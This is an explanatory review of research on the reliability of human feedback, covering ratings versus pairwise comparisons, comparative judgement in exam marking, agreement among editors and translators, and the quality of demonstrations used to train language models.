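The researchers suggest that annotators pay attention to different things in each task. They asked some annotators for their reasons, and the responses to one pair of answers show how this might happen. The instructions were to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling", and neither answer met them all. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of the two called the shorter answer "kind of boring in comparison".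 The people who scored the answers checked them against the instructions. They gave the shorter one a 4 and the longer one a 2, because the longer one broke more of the rules. The explanation is plausible, but a few examples can't establish a general rule, and the paper's abstract describes the reverse pattern for another pair, in which raters favoured the denser answer and people comparing favoured accuracy.

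### Does each channel favour its own models?

Bansal and colleagues also found that the choice between ratings and comparisons can affect which model looks better. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, score thousands of answers and choose between them, then trained one reward model on the scores and another on the choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B to each of 553 new prompts. Human annotators judged the picked answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how much this selection raised Alpaca's win rate.

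| How people judged the answers | Picked by the model trained on ratings | Picked by the model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

One would expect this if people weigh qualities differently when rating than when comparing. A reward model trained on comparisons would pick answers with the qualities that win comparisons, so people who judge by comparing would like those answers more.

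Among human judges, however, only those who compared the answers showed a clear preference, which was for the picks of the comparison-trained model. People who rated the answers hardly distinguished between the two models' picks, since a gap of 0.7 points is well within the sampling error for 553 prompts.

The pattern was more symmetrical when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the judging and the researchers used a different reward model. Its comparisons favoured the comparison-trained model by 3.4 points, and its ratings favoured the rating-trained model by 5.7. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may simply have learned its tendencies in one of the tasks. The different training methods don't explain the effect, because it remained when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training.

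All the reward models learned from AI labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether human labels would give the same result. It still gives developers a reason to be careful when they train and test a model with the same type of feedback, because some of the apparent improvement may not show up with the other type.

### The same people in both tasks

The effect of the channel is easier to isolate when the same people give both ratings and comparisons. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 computer science students to judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Two students judged each pair. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two answers and marked whether the winner was a little or much better.

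The students agreed about as well when rating answers as when comparing them. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for strength of preference, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the ratings also cover differences between answers to different prompts. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons. They found no evidence that comparisons were more reliable.

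They also measured how often each student gave the same result in both tasks. The figures can be broken down in the same way as those of Bansal and colleagues:

| Who was compared | Same result | Tie on one side only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate panels, one rating and one comparing (Bansal and colleagues) | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| One student, rating and comparing (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
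| Two students, both comparing (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two students, both rating (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 54% | 32% | 14% |

When a student switched between rating and comparing the same answers, the two results failed to match 40% of the time. They matched about as often as the results of two students doing the same task, and contradicted each other less often. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things, because the people and answers were the same in both. But no student repeated the same task, so some of the mismatch must be ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a comparison made the same choice 68% of the time, which suggests that the change of task explains fairly little of the mismatch.

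Students mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two tasks, and the correlation between the sizes of their disagreements was only 0.2. The researchers infer that difficulty depends more on the task than on the answers. But with only two students per pair, the size of a disagreement is a very noisy measure of difficulty, so the correlation would be low even if the same pairs were hard in both tasks.

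A study of art experts was more favourable to comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five assigned to each of three types of painting. They rated each painting on five aspects, such as composition, and compared pairs of paintings on the same aspects. The researchers turned each person's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

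The rankings based on comparisons took far more work. For each aspect, a specialist gave a painting one score but judged it in about 24 comparisons. The ratings took around 7 hours and the comparisons around 108. By the Spearman-Brown formula, nine specialists giving ratings would produce an average ranking about as reliable as five making comparisons, and would need only about 13 hours. The paper says that a control with equal numbers of judgments confirms the advantage of comparisons, but the appendices it cites as evidence instead report agreement on single judgments and results for smaller panels.

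The figures for single judgments are the better evidence. The researchers converted the ratings into choices between the same pairs and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, corrected for chance. Kappa was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 12 of the 15 combinations of aspect and type of painting. The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain some of this gap, because all the specialists rated the paintings first and compared them at least two days later.

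Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions described images. Comparisons were faster on average than ratings and produced higher agreement, but eight people are weak evidence about annotators in general. Comparisons were slower for the specialists in Chinese painting, who spent an average of about 42 seconds on each pair and 34 seconds on each single painting. Comparisons may also lose their speed advantage when the items are long chatbot answers rather than short captions, because the annotator has to read two instead of one.

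### Order and absolute level

In these studies, comparisons had a modest advantage over ratings per judgment for putting items in order. This advantage was largest for items that people struggle to place on a scale, such as phrases with negatives, and absent in the Anthropic dialogues, which are closest to the data that chatbot developers use. The case for comparisons is weaker per hour of work. A developer with thousands of answers to rank may do better to collect more ratings, as the painting study suggests, and use comparisons for answers with similar scores.

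Only ratings show how good an item is in absolute terms. In the "peeling" example, both answers failed the task, but the comparison still produced a winner. The scores of 4 and 2 out of 7 at least show that neither answer was very good. Ratings also show how far apart two answers are, whereas comparisons show this only after many judgments.

The painting study shows how ratings and comparisons can be combined. Comparisons determined the order of the paintings, and a few paintings whose scores the specialists closely agreed on served as fixed points on the 1-to-5 scale. The researchers tested this with two methods for turning comparisons into scores. With the fixed points, the two sets of scores differed by 0.157 points on average. Without them, the difference was 0.282, although the order of the paintings stayed much the same.

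The fixed points are only as reliable as the ratings used to set them. The specialists had studied reference paintings for every score level and could look at them again while they worked, yet their average scores still differed widely. Choosing paintings on which they disagreed little avoids most of this problem, but it can't show whether all five were too generous. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* therefore describes the result as a scale on which its experts agree, not a universal measure of beauty.

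## Marking and comparing the same essays: evidence from examinations

Exam boards also choose between ratings and comparisons, and their researchers have tested both with trained examiners. In England, one examiner usually marks each exam essay against a mark scheme, which describes the work that earns each range of marks. In comparative judgement, examiners see two students' essays and choose the better one. Each essay appears in many pairs, usually with different judges, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the choices into a score for each essay.

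Supporters of comparative judgement have reported very high reliability. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. According to Barber's *Five go marking an exam question*, supporters typically claim reliabilities above 0.93, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking.

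A reliability figure for marking usually describes one examiner's mark, while the 0.97 describes scores that pool the choices of many judges. If a single mark has a reliability of 0.65, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.90 for the average of five marks and 0.95 for the average of ten. The 0.97 also comes from a statistic that can be badly inflated.

### Scale separation reliability

That statistic, scale separation reliability (SSR), estimates how much of the variance in the scripts' scores reflects real differences between them:

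SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

The standard errors come from the Bradley-Terry model and show how uncertain each score is. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial in which 28 judges compared 357 design and technology portfolios. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 points and a typical standard error of 0.67. Squaring these gives about 8.9 and 0.45, so SSR was (8.9 − 0.45) / 8.9, or 0.95.

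If SSR works as intended, two separate groups of judges who each achieve an SSR of 0.8 should produce scores that correlate at about 0.8. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Scale Separation Reliability* with data from 26 groups of judges, whose SSR averaged 0.80. They split each group into random halves in up to 1,000 ways. On average, the SSR of one half matched the correlation between the two halves' scores reasonably well, but in a single assessment the two figures could differ by as much as 0.3. The software in these assessments avoided repeating pairs, but the paper does not mention matching scripts by quality, the practice that inflates SSR.

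### How adaptive pairing inflates the figure

Comparing a very good essay with a very bad one adds little information, because the result is predictable. Adaptive comparative judgement therefore uses the results so far to pair scripts of similar quality. In the trial that Kimbell describes, the first round of pairs was random. In the next three rounds, the software paired scripts with the same number of wins. After that, it recalculated the scores after every round and looked for pairs about 0.67 points apart, a gap at which the better script should win two times in three. The judges compared fewer than 6% of all possible pairs.

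Suppose that all the scripts are equally good and the judges toss coins. Half the scripts win in the first round. The software then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, and after a few rounds it has sorted the scripts by luck. The software now seldom pairs lucky scripts with unlucky ones, so there are few comparisons that could show they are equally good.

The model estimates the gap between scripts that were never compared by adding up the gaps between scripts that were. Suppose that script A won two-thirds of its comparisons with B by chance, and that B did the same against C, and C against D. Each gap is 0.69 points, which puts A about 2.1 points ahead of D. The model will predict that A beats D 89% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. The chance results don't cancel out along the chain, because the software also used them to put the scripts in order. The resulting errors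 stretch the scale and raise the variance of the scores. Because the model treats close pairs as highly informative, the standard errors don't grow to match, so SSR goes up.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations that produced scale separation reliabilities (SSRs) above 0.8 from random data, which contain no information about quality.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then looked for the same effect in real judgments of English essays. SSR was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.70 with random pairs. To measure how far the adaptive scale had stretched, they had judges compare every essay in a subset with every other. Correcting for the stretch reduced the adaptive figure to 0.82. The final analysis put the corrected figure at 0.84 and the figure for random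 pairs at 0.72. The corrected figure is still higher than the one for random pairs, but the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

### The developers' reply

Kimbell reports that the developers of the adaptive method accepted the criticism. They had seen a sign of the problem themselves when two teams of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. The gap was much smaller in two studies of mathematics work, which found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 with SSRs of around 0.9.

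After running simulations, the developers recommended pairing scripts at least 1.5 points apart and not trusting SSR until after 15 rounds. Bramley told Kimbell that this was sensible and would remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell replied that developers can adjust the degree of adaptivity to balance speed against bias.

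A rough calculation supports Bramley's doubt. A comparison is most informative when each script has an even chance of winning. Comparing scripts 1.5 points apart provides about 60% of that maximum information. Random pairs provide about 50% on average if the scripts' true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic. The safer version of adaptive pairing therefore saves little work for such scripts, but much more for scripts that are very easy to tell apart.

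No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, has stopped investigating adaptive pairing, according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024). But random pairing needs many comparisons. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the bias and stability of the results*, recommend 41 per item, though they note that this number partly depends on the conditions they simulated.

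### Is it the comparing or the number of judges?

Even without the inflation, comparative judgement often beats a single examiner's mark. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), asked whether this is because people compare better than they mark or because more people judge each essay. They used the 150 essays from the adaptive pairing experiment, which came from the GCSE, the exam that students in England take at 16. Seventeen other examiners had also marked all 150 essays.

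Reliability figures for marks and comparisons are on different scales, so Benton and Gallacher instead measured predictive value, the correlation between the essay scores and the same students' results in English coursework and English literature.

| Source of the scores | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
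| One mark, adjusted for the examiner | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Random comparisons (16 judges) | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive comparisons (18 judges) | 25.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons reconstructed from marks | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

In the key test, Benton and Gallacher reconstructed the comparisons from marks. Wherever a judge had compared two essays, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given those essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They broke ties at random and assigned a different examiner to each judge. This kept the pairs and the number of opinions the same. The resulting scores predicted the students' other results about as well as scores from the real comparisons did, so putting two essays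 side by side had not produced better judgments.

Part of the advantage of comparisons over a single mark was statistical. Adjusting each examiner's marks for harshness and spread closed almost half the gap between one mark and random comparisons. Averaging two adjusted marks closed the rest and took less time than the comparisons.

The time estimates are rough. Examiners recalled how long they had spent on two questions together, which Benton and Gallacher estimated at about 11 minutes, assigning 7 to the essay. Splitting the 11 minutes in proportion to the marks available would give the essay about 8. But even if marking an essay once took 9 minutes, double marking would take 18, still less than the comparisons. The design probably favoured comparisons, because the examiners who made them were experienced markers of this exam paper, while those who marked the essays were new to it. The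 small differences in the table could be due to chance, because the correlations cover fewer than 130 students.

### History answers

A study by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, found more favourable results for comparisons. *Rank ordering versus marking* (Holmes, Black and Morin, 2017) used 60 answers to each of three history questions. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners compared random pairs of answers and also ranked the whole set, using six or seven sample answers as reference points. Six to eight examiners had marked the answers in a related study.

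The correlation between two examiners' marks averaged 0.52 to 0.54, depending on the question, and between their rankings 0.50 to 0.57. The comparisons had a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.87 or 0.88, but that figure pools 23 to 27 comparisons of each answer, whereas the correlations are between two examiners. When the researchers combined all the examiners' judgements for each method, the three methods predicted the students' marks on another history paper almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.56 to 0.58.

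Holmes and colleagues worked out how much labour each method needed for one question. A single mark had a predictive value of 0.47, and the average of two marks 0.54. Comparisons reached 0.48 with about 4 per answer and 0.55 with 5. Each comparison took about 5 minutes and covered two answers, so the work per answer came to 10.5 and 12.5 minutes. The researchers assumed that marking took about as long as ranking, roughly 15 minutes per answer. On that assumption, comparisons would be far quicker than double marking.

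They did not time the marking, however. If one mark took 6 minutes, double marking would be slightly quicker than comparing. The Bradley-Terry model also came close to failing with so few comparisons, so an exam board would need extra ones for safety. The four or five comparisons of an answer would usually come from several examiners, so even the version of comparative judgement with the fewest comparisons benefits from pooling opinions, unlike a single mark.

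### Four methods at equal labour

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, timed the new methods directly, using 15 experienced examiners and 450 GCSE English essays, 150 for each of three methods. The examiners compared random pairs, ranked packs of ten, and marked with a simplified scheme. Examiners normally choose a level for each of two skills and then an exact mark within that level. The simplified scheme, called "levels-only", omits the exact mark. A method's predictive value is the correlation between its results and students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

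| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 150 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mark scheme | 1 | 22 | Not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 23 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 23 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Pairs | 4 | 18 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 6 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pairs | 18.7 | 85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Three levels-only marks took about as long as one ordinary mark and predicted the other essay significantly better. Comparing pairs would look like the best method if time were unlimited, but it needed nearly four times as many hours to achieve a similar result.

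One levels-only mark also predicted about as well as the usual mark for the same essays (0.62 against 0.63), and took 3.1 minutes instead of 8.9. Choosing an exact mark within a level evidently added little. Some of the time saved may be due to the setting, since the usual marks came from a real exam and examiners were under much less pressure in the trial.

The differences in predictive value between the three new methods were not statistically significant, partly because each method used different essays. The essays in the packs were harder to predict from to begin with. The reliability figures are not strictly comparable either, because Walland and Benton replaced SSR for pairs and packs with a formula that was more accurate in simulations. SSR can be far too low as well as too high. With four random pairs per essay, it was −0.62, which is impossible for a share of variance, while the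 other formula gave 0.38.

The levels-only marks suggest why comparing had so little advantage. Differences in harshness between examiners accounted for only 3% of the variance in single marks. Another 34% came from examiners disagreeing about particular essays and from random error. Comparisons cancel out differences in harshness, but they don't remove the disagreement about particular essays or the random error.

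Speed was a poor guide to the quality of an examiner's judgments. The fastest examiner typically spent 38 seconds on a pair and agreed well with the others. The researchers excluded one examiner's comparisons as inconsistent, and that examiner typically spent five and a half minutes on a pair.

### Counting hours and judges

A developer choosing between ratings and comparisons can run the same kind of test. Each method should get similar annotators and the same number of paid hours, not the same number of judgments. The developer should check the results against evidence from outside the test, such as expert fact-checks.

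Reliability also depends on how many people rate each answer, because annotators bring the same tastes to every judgment. Suppose the true quality of a set of answers has a variance of 2, and each rating adds a variance of 0.5 from the annotator's lasting taste and 0.5 from momentary noise. Ten ratings from ten people have a reliability of 0.95. Ten ratings from two people, five each, have a reliability of 0.87 as a measure of what annotators in general think. More ratings from the same two people can't raise it above 0.89, which four people would reach by rating each answer once.

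SSR would not detect this problem, because the usual standard errors are calculated as if every comparison were independent, even when the same judge made many of them. Two judges with similar tastes could produce a high SSR by making hundreds of comparisons. To find out whether other people would agree, a developer has to compare scores from separate groups of judges, as Verhavert and colleagues did.

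## Edits: what people change, and whether others would change the same

An editor has to decide whether anything is wrong, where the problem is, and what should replace it. Two editors may agree that a sentence needs work and still rewrite it differently.

Researchers have studied such disagreements longest in grammar correction. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) had ten native English speakers correct the same 50 essays by students in Singapore. One sentence began "To put it in the nutshell", and no two people corrected the whole sentence the same way. Eight changed "the nutshell" to "a nutshell", one wrote "In summary", and one left the phrase alone. Later in the sentence, five kept "testing result", three changed it to "test results", and the other two changed only one of the words. Bryant and Ng consider all ten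 versions valid.

### Whether, where and what

Few studies measure the three judgments separately, but Bryant and Ng cite two that come close. In one, three people judged only whether each of 200 sentences was correct, and the kappas were 0.16, 0.23 and 0.40. In the other, researchers removed a preposition from each of 200 well-written sentences, and two people only had to fill the gap. Their kappa was 0.7, and when they disagreed, both prepositions often fitted.

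These figures suggest that people agree more about how to fix a sentence than about whether it is wrong. But the tasks were very different, and an otherwise clean sentence with one missing word is easier to judge than a learner's own writing.

The ten correctors provide better evidence, because they all worked on the same essays. Bryant and Ng compared their corrections using a score called F0.5:

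F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

On average, one person's corrections scored 45.9 out of 100 against another's. The score combines precision, the share of the first person's corrections that the second also made, and recall, the share of the second person's corrections that the first also made, with more weight on precision.

This low score is partly due to disagreement about whether to correct something. The person who corrected the most made 5,560 corrections, and the person who corrected the least made 2,391. Even if the 5,560 had included all 2,391, the two people's scores against each other would average only about 64.

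People can also agree that there is an error but mark its boundaries differently. Bryant and Ng cite a study of translation errors in which annotators often agreed roughly where an error was but not where it began and ended. Given "had go", some marked only "go" and others marked both words, though either correction gives "had gone".

People agreed much more on errors with one obvious fix. When Bryant and Ng compared each person's corrections with those of the other nine combined, scores for noun number and subject-verb agreement were just under 90, while word choice and word order scored far lower. The number of corrections each person made also varied less for errors with an obvious fix. The ten people made between 95 and 162 corrections to subject-verb agreement, but between 212 and 623 to word choice.

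### Why exact overlap understates agreement

Suppose a sentence contains one error with two equally good fixes, and two correctors each pick one at random. Their corrections are always good but match only half the time. With four equally good fixes, they match a quarter of the time.

One remedy is to compare each person's edits with those of several others and count only the closest match for each sentence. The average score then rose from 45.9 against one person to 61.8 against three, 67.3 against five and 72.6 against nine. Bryant and Ng treat 72.6 as a realistic ceiling for correction software because people averaged no higher.

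But the rise doesn't prove that all the variation was harmless. The score of the best software system in the study rose almost as much, from 28.2 to 53.5, because more reference versions mean more chances of a match. A corrector who misses an error is also not penalized if one of the nine missed it too.

A second-pass test directly measures how often one person accepts another's corrected text. One person corrects a text, a second person corrects it again, and agreement is the share of sentences the second leaves unchanged. Syvokon and Nahorna (2021), in *UA-GEC*, ran this test on 200 Ukrainian sentences with two correctors who had degrees in Ukrainian linguistics. Agreement was 64% when one corrector went second and 75% when the other did. Earlier studies found 37% and 59% for English, and 69% and 91% for Russian.

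These percentages include sentences that needed no correction. The Ukrainian texts had about 1.1 errors per sentence, so about a third of the sentences would have had none if the errors were spread at random. If the second person left all of those alone, they accepted only about 47% and 63% of the rest. Still, the second person made only 2.9 or 1.2 corrections per 100 words and punctuation marks, depending on who had gone first, compared with 7.1 in the corpus as a whole.

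The test can also overstate agreement. The second person sees the edited text and may accept wording they would not have chosen, or overlook an error that the first person missed. And if the first person needlessly swapped one good phrase for another, the second has no reason to change it back.

### Translators and highlighted errors

Professional translators often correct machine translations, a job known as post-editing. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied how highlighting likely errors affects this work. They had 24 translators, 12 working in Italian and 12 in Dutch, correct machine translations of the same medical abstracts and social media posts. Some translators saw no highlights, some saw highlights chosen by one of two automatic methods, and some saw highlights on passages that at least two of three other translators had changed.

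Agreement on which characters to edit averaged 73% across these conditions, even though the highlights overlapped by only 15% to 39%. Translators evidently found many of the same problems whatever the researchers highlighted. But the 73% is agreement between conditions, not between individual translators, and the amount of editing also varied widely. Translators working into Italian changed 5% of the characters without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while those working into Dutch changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them.

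Each condition had only three translators per language, so a few unusually light or heavy editors could have affected these rates. Sarti and colleagues found that whether a passage went unedited depended strongly on the translator, and they call the choice "highly subjective". An unedited passage is therefore weak evidence that the translation was good.

Highlights can also attract edits. Dutch translators who saw highlights based on other people's edits were 4.3 times as likely to change a highlighted character as an unhighlighted one. Among Dutch translators who never saw them, the ratio for the same highlights was 2.6. The highlights marked real problems, but they probably also drew attention away from the rest of the text. The Italian results don't show this effect. The ratio was 4.6 for translators who saw the highlights and 6.0 for those who didn't.

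Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, to see how many the translators would miss. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without highlights, but most said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing.

Other translators then scored a sample of the passages before and after editing. Quality generally improved, and faster editors did no worse than slower ones.

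### Anchoring on the draft

Editors tend to keep what is already on the page. This saves time when the draft is good, but it becomes a bias, called anchoring, when they keep wording they would have rejected if they had started from scratch.

Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, gave professional editors three German translations of the same 460 English passages. Expert raters then marked the errors and calculated an average penalty per passage, where lower is better.

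| Draft | Penalty before editing | Penalty after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Professional human translation | 3.79 | 3.53 |
| Leading machine translation | 3.30 | 2.98 |
| Average machine translation | 6.45 | 3.83 |

Editing helped the weakest draft most, but the edited version was still worse than the others. It was even worse than the leading machine translation had been before editing. Editors therefore did not fix every problem, and the quality of the final text still depended on the quality of the draft.

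Editors changed 68% of the leading machine's passages but only 35% of the human translator's, although the human translations had the higher penalty. Raters had found errors in about 69% of the machine passages and 62% of the human ones, so the editors must have left many faulty human passages unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in human writing because its patterns are familiar. The editors may also have been more reluctant to change a colleague's work, if they could tell who had written it.

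A second round of editing by new people did not help the German human translations, whose penalty was 3.70 afterwards. Some passages got worse during editing, though the averages improved. Still, starting from a good draft works well. The edited version of the leading machine translation was in the top quality group for both German and a second language pair, at about 60% of the estimated cost of a new human translation.

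### Professional writers and AI prose

Style edits to fiction can't be checked against rules, as grammar corrections can, or against a source text, as translations can. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers with creative writing training to improve 1,057 AI-written paragraphs, mostly fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits, which form the LAMP dataset, and labelled each with one of seven faults, such as cliché or unnecessary exposition.

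Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they chose was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.23 when a match also required naming the same fault. Some of the overlap is due to chance, since the overlap would have been about 0.5 if each writer had marked a random half of every paragraph.

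All three writers objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One cut it to "The numbers stared back", another rewrote it so the numbers were "barreling over one another", and the third deleted it. They agreed on where the problem was, but each fixed it differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues welcome this variety because it keeps edited writing from all sounding the same.

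Some writers mostly replaced text, while others made more cuts. Five of the 18 edited 57% of the paragraphs, so a model trained on the edits will still learn their habits more than the other writers'.

The researchers also tested whether the edits had improved the paragraphs. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs (the AI original, another writer's edit and an AI edit) without knowing which was which. Three people judged each set, and nobody judged a paragraph they had already seen. The writer's edit came first 65% of the time, and the original came last 60% of the time. Combined with the average ranks, these figures imply that judges preferred the writer's edit to the original in 65% to 85% of cases.

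This is good evidence that the edits helped on average. But the judges had all worked on the same project and learned to look for the same seven faults. Readers without that training might have liked some of the original phrases.

### Reward models trained on the edits

If an edited paragraph is better than its original, every edit provides a comparison for training a reward model. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained models on 1,000 such pairs from LAMP, together with the writers' quality scores. The best model chose the same text as human judges 74% of the time, averaged over five datasets. Pangram, an existing tool for detecting AI-written text, averaged 65% when the researchers counted the more human-looking text as its choice.

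| Dataset | What the judges compared | Reward model | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI writing | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | AI writing with human or other AI writing | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP test set | Original and edited AI paragraphs | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Two AI answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |

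The detector's results point to a weakness in the training data. In every LAMP pair, the better paragraph is the one a person revised. A reward model can therefore score well by detecting signs of human writing, whether or not the writing is good. The near-perfect result on Synthetic Mirror could come entirely from this shortcut.

The 67% result for pairs of human texts is clearly better than guessing, but it depends on the choice of model. Versions based on Llama 3.1, a larger model, scored between 36% and 54% on the same pairs after training on the same writers' work. On answers judged by the public, even the best model did no better than chance, which may mean that professional writers' edits are a poor guide to what most chatbot users want.

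Chakrabarty and colleagues also had nine professional writers rank AI drafts and AI-edited versions of them. The reward model agreed with the writers 66% of the time. Agreement was 55% when the model's scores for two texts were within half a point of each other and 80% when they were more than three points apart, so the gap between two scores is a rough guide to how much better one text is.

### Avoiding work and finding work

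An annotator who rates an answer only has to point out a serious flaw, while an editor has to fix it. Wang and colleagues inspected samples of the cases where HelpSteer3's editors had disagreed with the written feedback, and found that the feedback was right more often than the editors. They suspect that the editors had an incentive to overlook problems that would take a lot of work to fix.

Wang and colleagues collected 3,274 cases in which an edit ignored the feedback and annotators later replaced it with a good one. That is more than half the number of general and science answers in their main set of edits.

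AI models trained on light edits can also learn to change too little. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to imitate the good edits returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback described clear problems. The researchers suggest that copying is an easy way for a model to match human edits, because people keep most of the original words. Further training that rewarded good edits over both bad edits and unchanged answers stopped the copying.

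HelpSteer3's human evaluation tested the finished AI editing system, not the human edits. Annotators judged the system's answers better than the originals for 16 prompts, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance.

People may also make unnecessary changes because their job is to edit. In LAMP, even the top-scoring paragraphs received an average of 2.4 edits, compared with 10.2 for paragraphs scored 2 out of 10 for quality. The scores were relative to each writer's own standards, though, so the highest-scoring paragraphs may still have had faults.

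An explicit quota could add to this pressure. In *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) advised 25 experienced editors to change 20% to 40% of each AI answer. The editors changed about 70% on average, and reported that rewriting whole sections could work better than changing parts of them. The upper limit therefore had little effect. It is unclear whether the lower limit caused needless edits, because editors could skip answers that needed no changes.

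Editors could also skip answers that needed too much work, and HelpSteer3 left out answers that most annotators found perfect or useless. These exclusions make the remaining edits more likely to be improvements. But a model trained only on such edits gets no examples of good drafts that an editor should leave alone.

### When "edited beats original" is safe

The inference is safest when an error has one clear fix, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. It is also reasonable for style if skilled people made the edits and the developer wants to satisfy readers with similar tastes. In the LAMP test, judges preferred the edited version 65% to 85% of the time. For comparison, two annotators agreed on about 73% of ordinary comparisons in the InstructGPT data. Such an edit therefore gives a useful but uncertain comparison label.

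Assuming that an edit improves the text is much less safe if editors had to change something, or could finish sooner by deleting difficult material. Editors also need to know the subject. Someone who believes that you should tilt your head back during a nosebleed could replace good advice with bad, and a second editor with the same belief would leave the mistake in place.

Even a sound edit can leave other mistakes in place, as in the half-corrected nosebleed answer, so a developer shouldn't treat every edited text as an example to imitate.

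Developers can test the inference by showing a sample of originals and edits, in random order and without labels, to people who did none of the editing. They should also give editors some texts that need no changes, to reveal needless editing, and some with planted errors, to show how much the editors miss.

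## Demonstrations: how good and how uniform human examples are

Good demonstrations can differ, so agreement is the wrong test for them. A developer needs to know how good the examples are and how much their quality varies, both between people and within each person's work.

Researchers can measure how consistent each demonstrator's work is by having graders score several pieces of it, then subtracting the variation that comes from the graders themselves. A writer whose answers are all worth 7 out of 10 is more reliable than one whose answers are worth 4 or 10 equally often, although both average 7.

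Uneven quality is harder to deal with in demonstrations than in ratings or comparisons, because a developer can average five people's ratings of one answer but not five people's essays. If one demonstration in ten is bad, a model that imitates the whole set faithfully will give a bad answer about one time in ten.

Developers can also judge a set of demonstrations by training a model on it and testing the model. This measures what they ultimately care about, but it is expensive, and if the model does poorly, the test doesn't show which demonstrator was at fault.

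### How early models compared with their demonstrators

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT's demonstrations indirectly. Graders preferred models trained on both demonstrations and comparisons over a model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations. That result reflects the training methods as well as the quality of the demonstrations.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared models' answers with those of the human demonstrators the models had learned to imitate. Both answered questions using a text-based web browser. Graders preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. That model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. Selecting answers this way can raise a model above the average quality of the examples it learned from.

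After training *Llama 2* on 27,540 demonstrations, Meta's researchers found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, and they moved their annotation effort to comparisons (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). They also noted that even skilled annotators wrote very differently from one another, and that the model learned from the badly written examples as well as the good ones.

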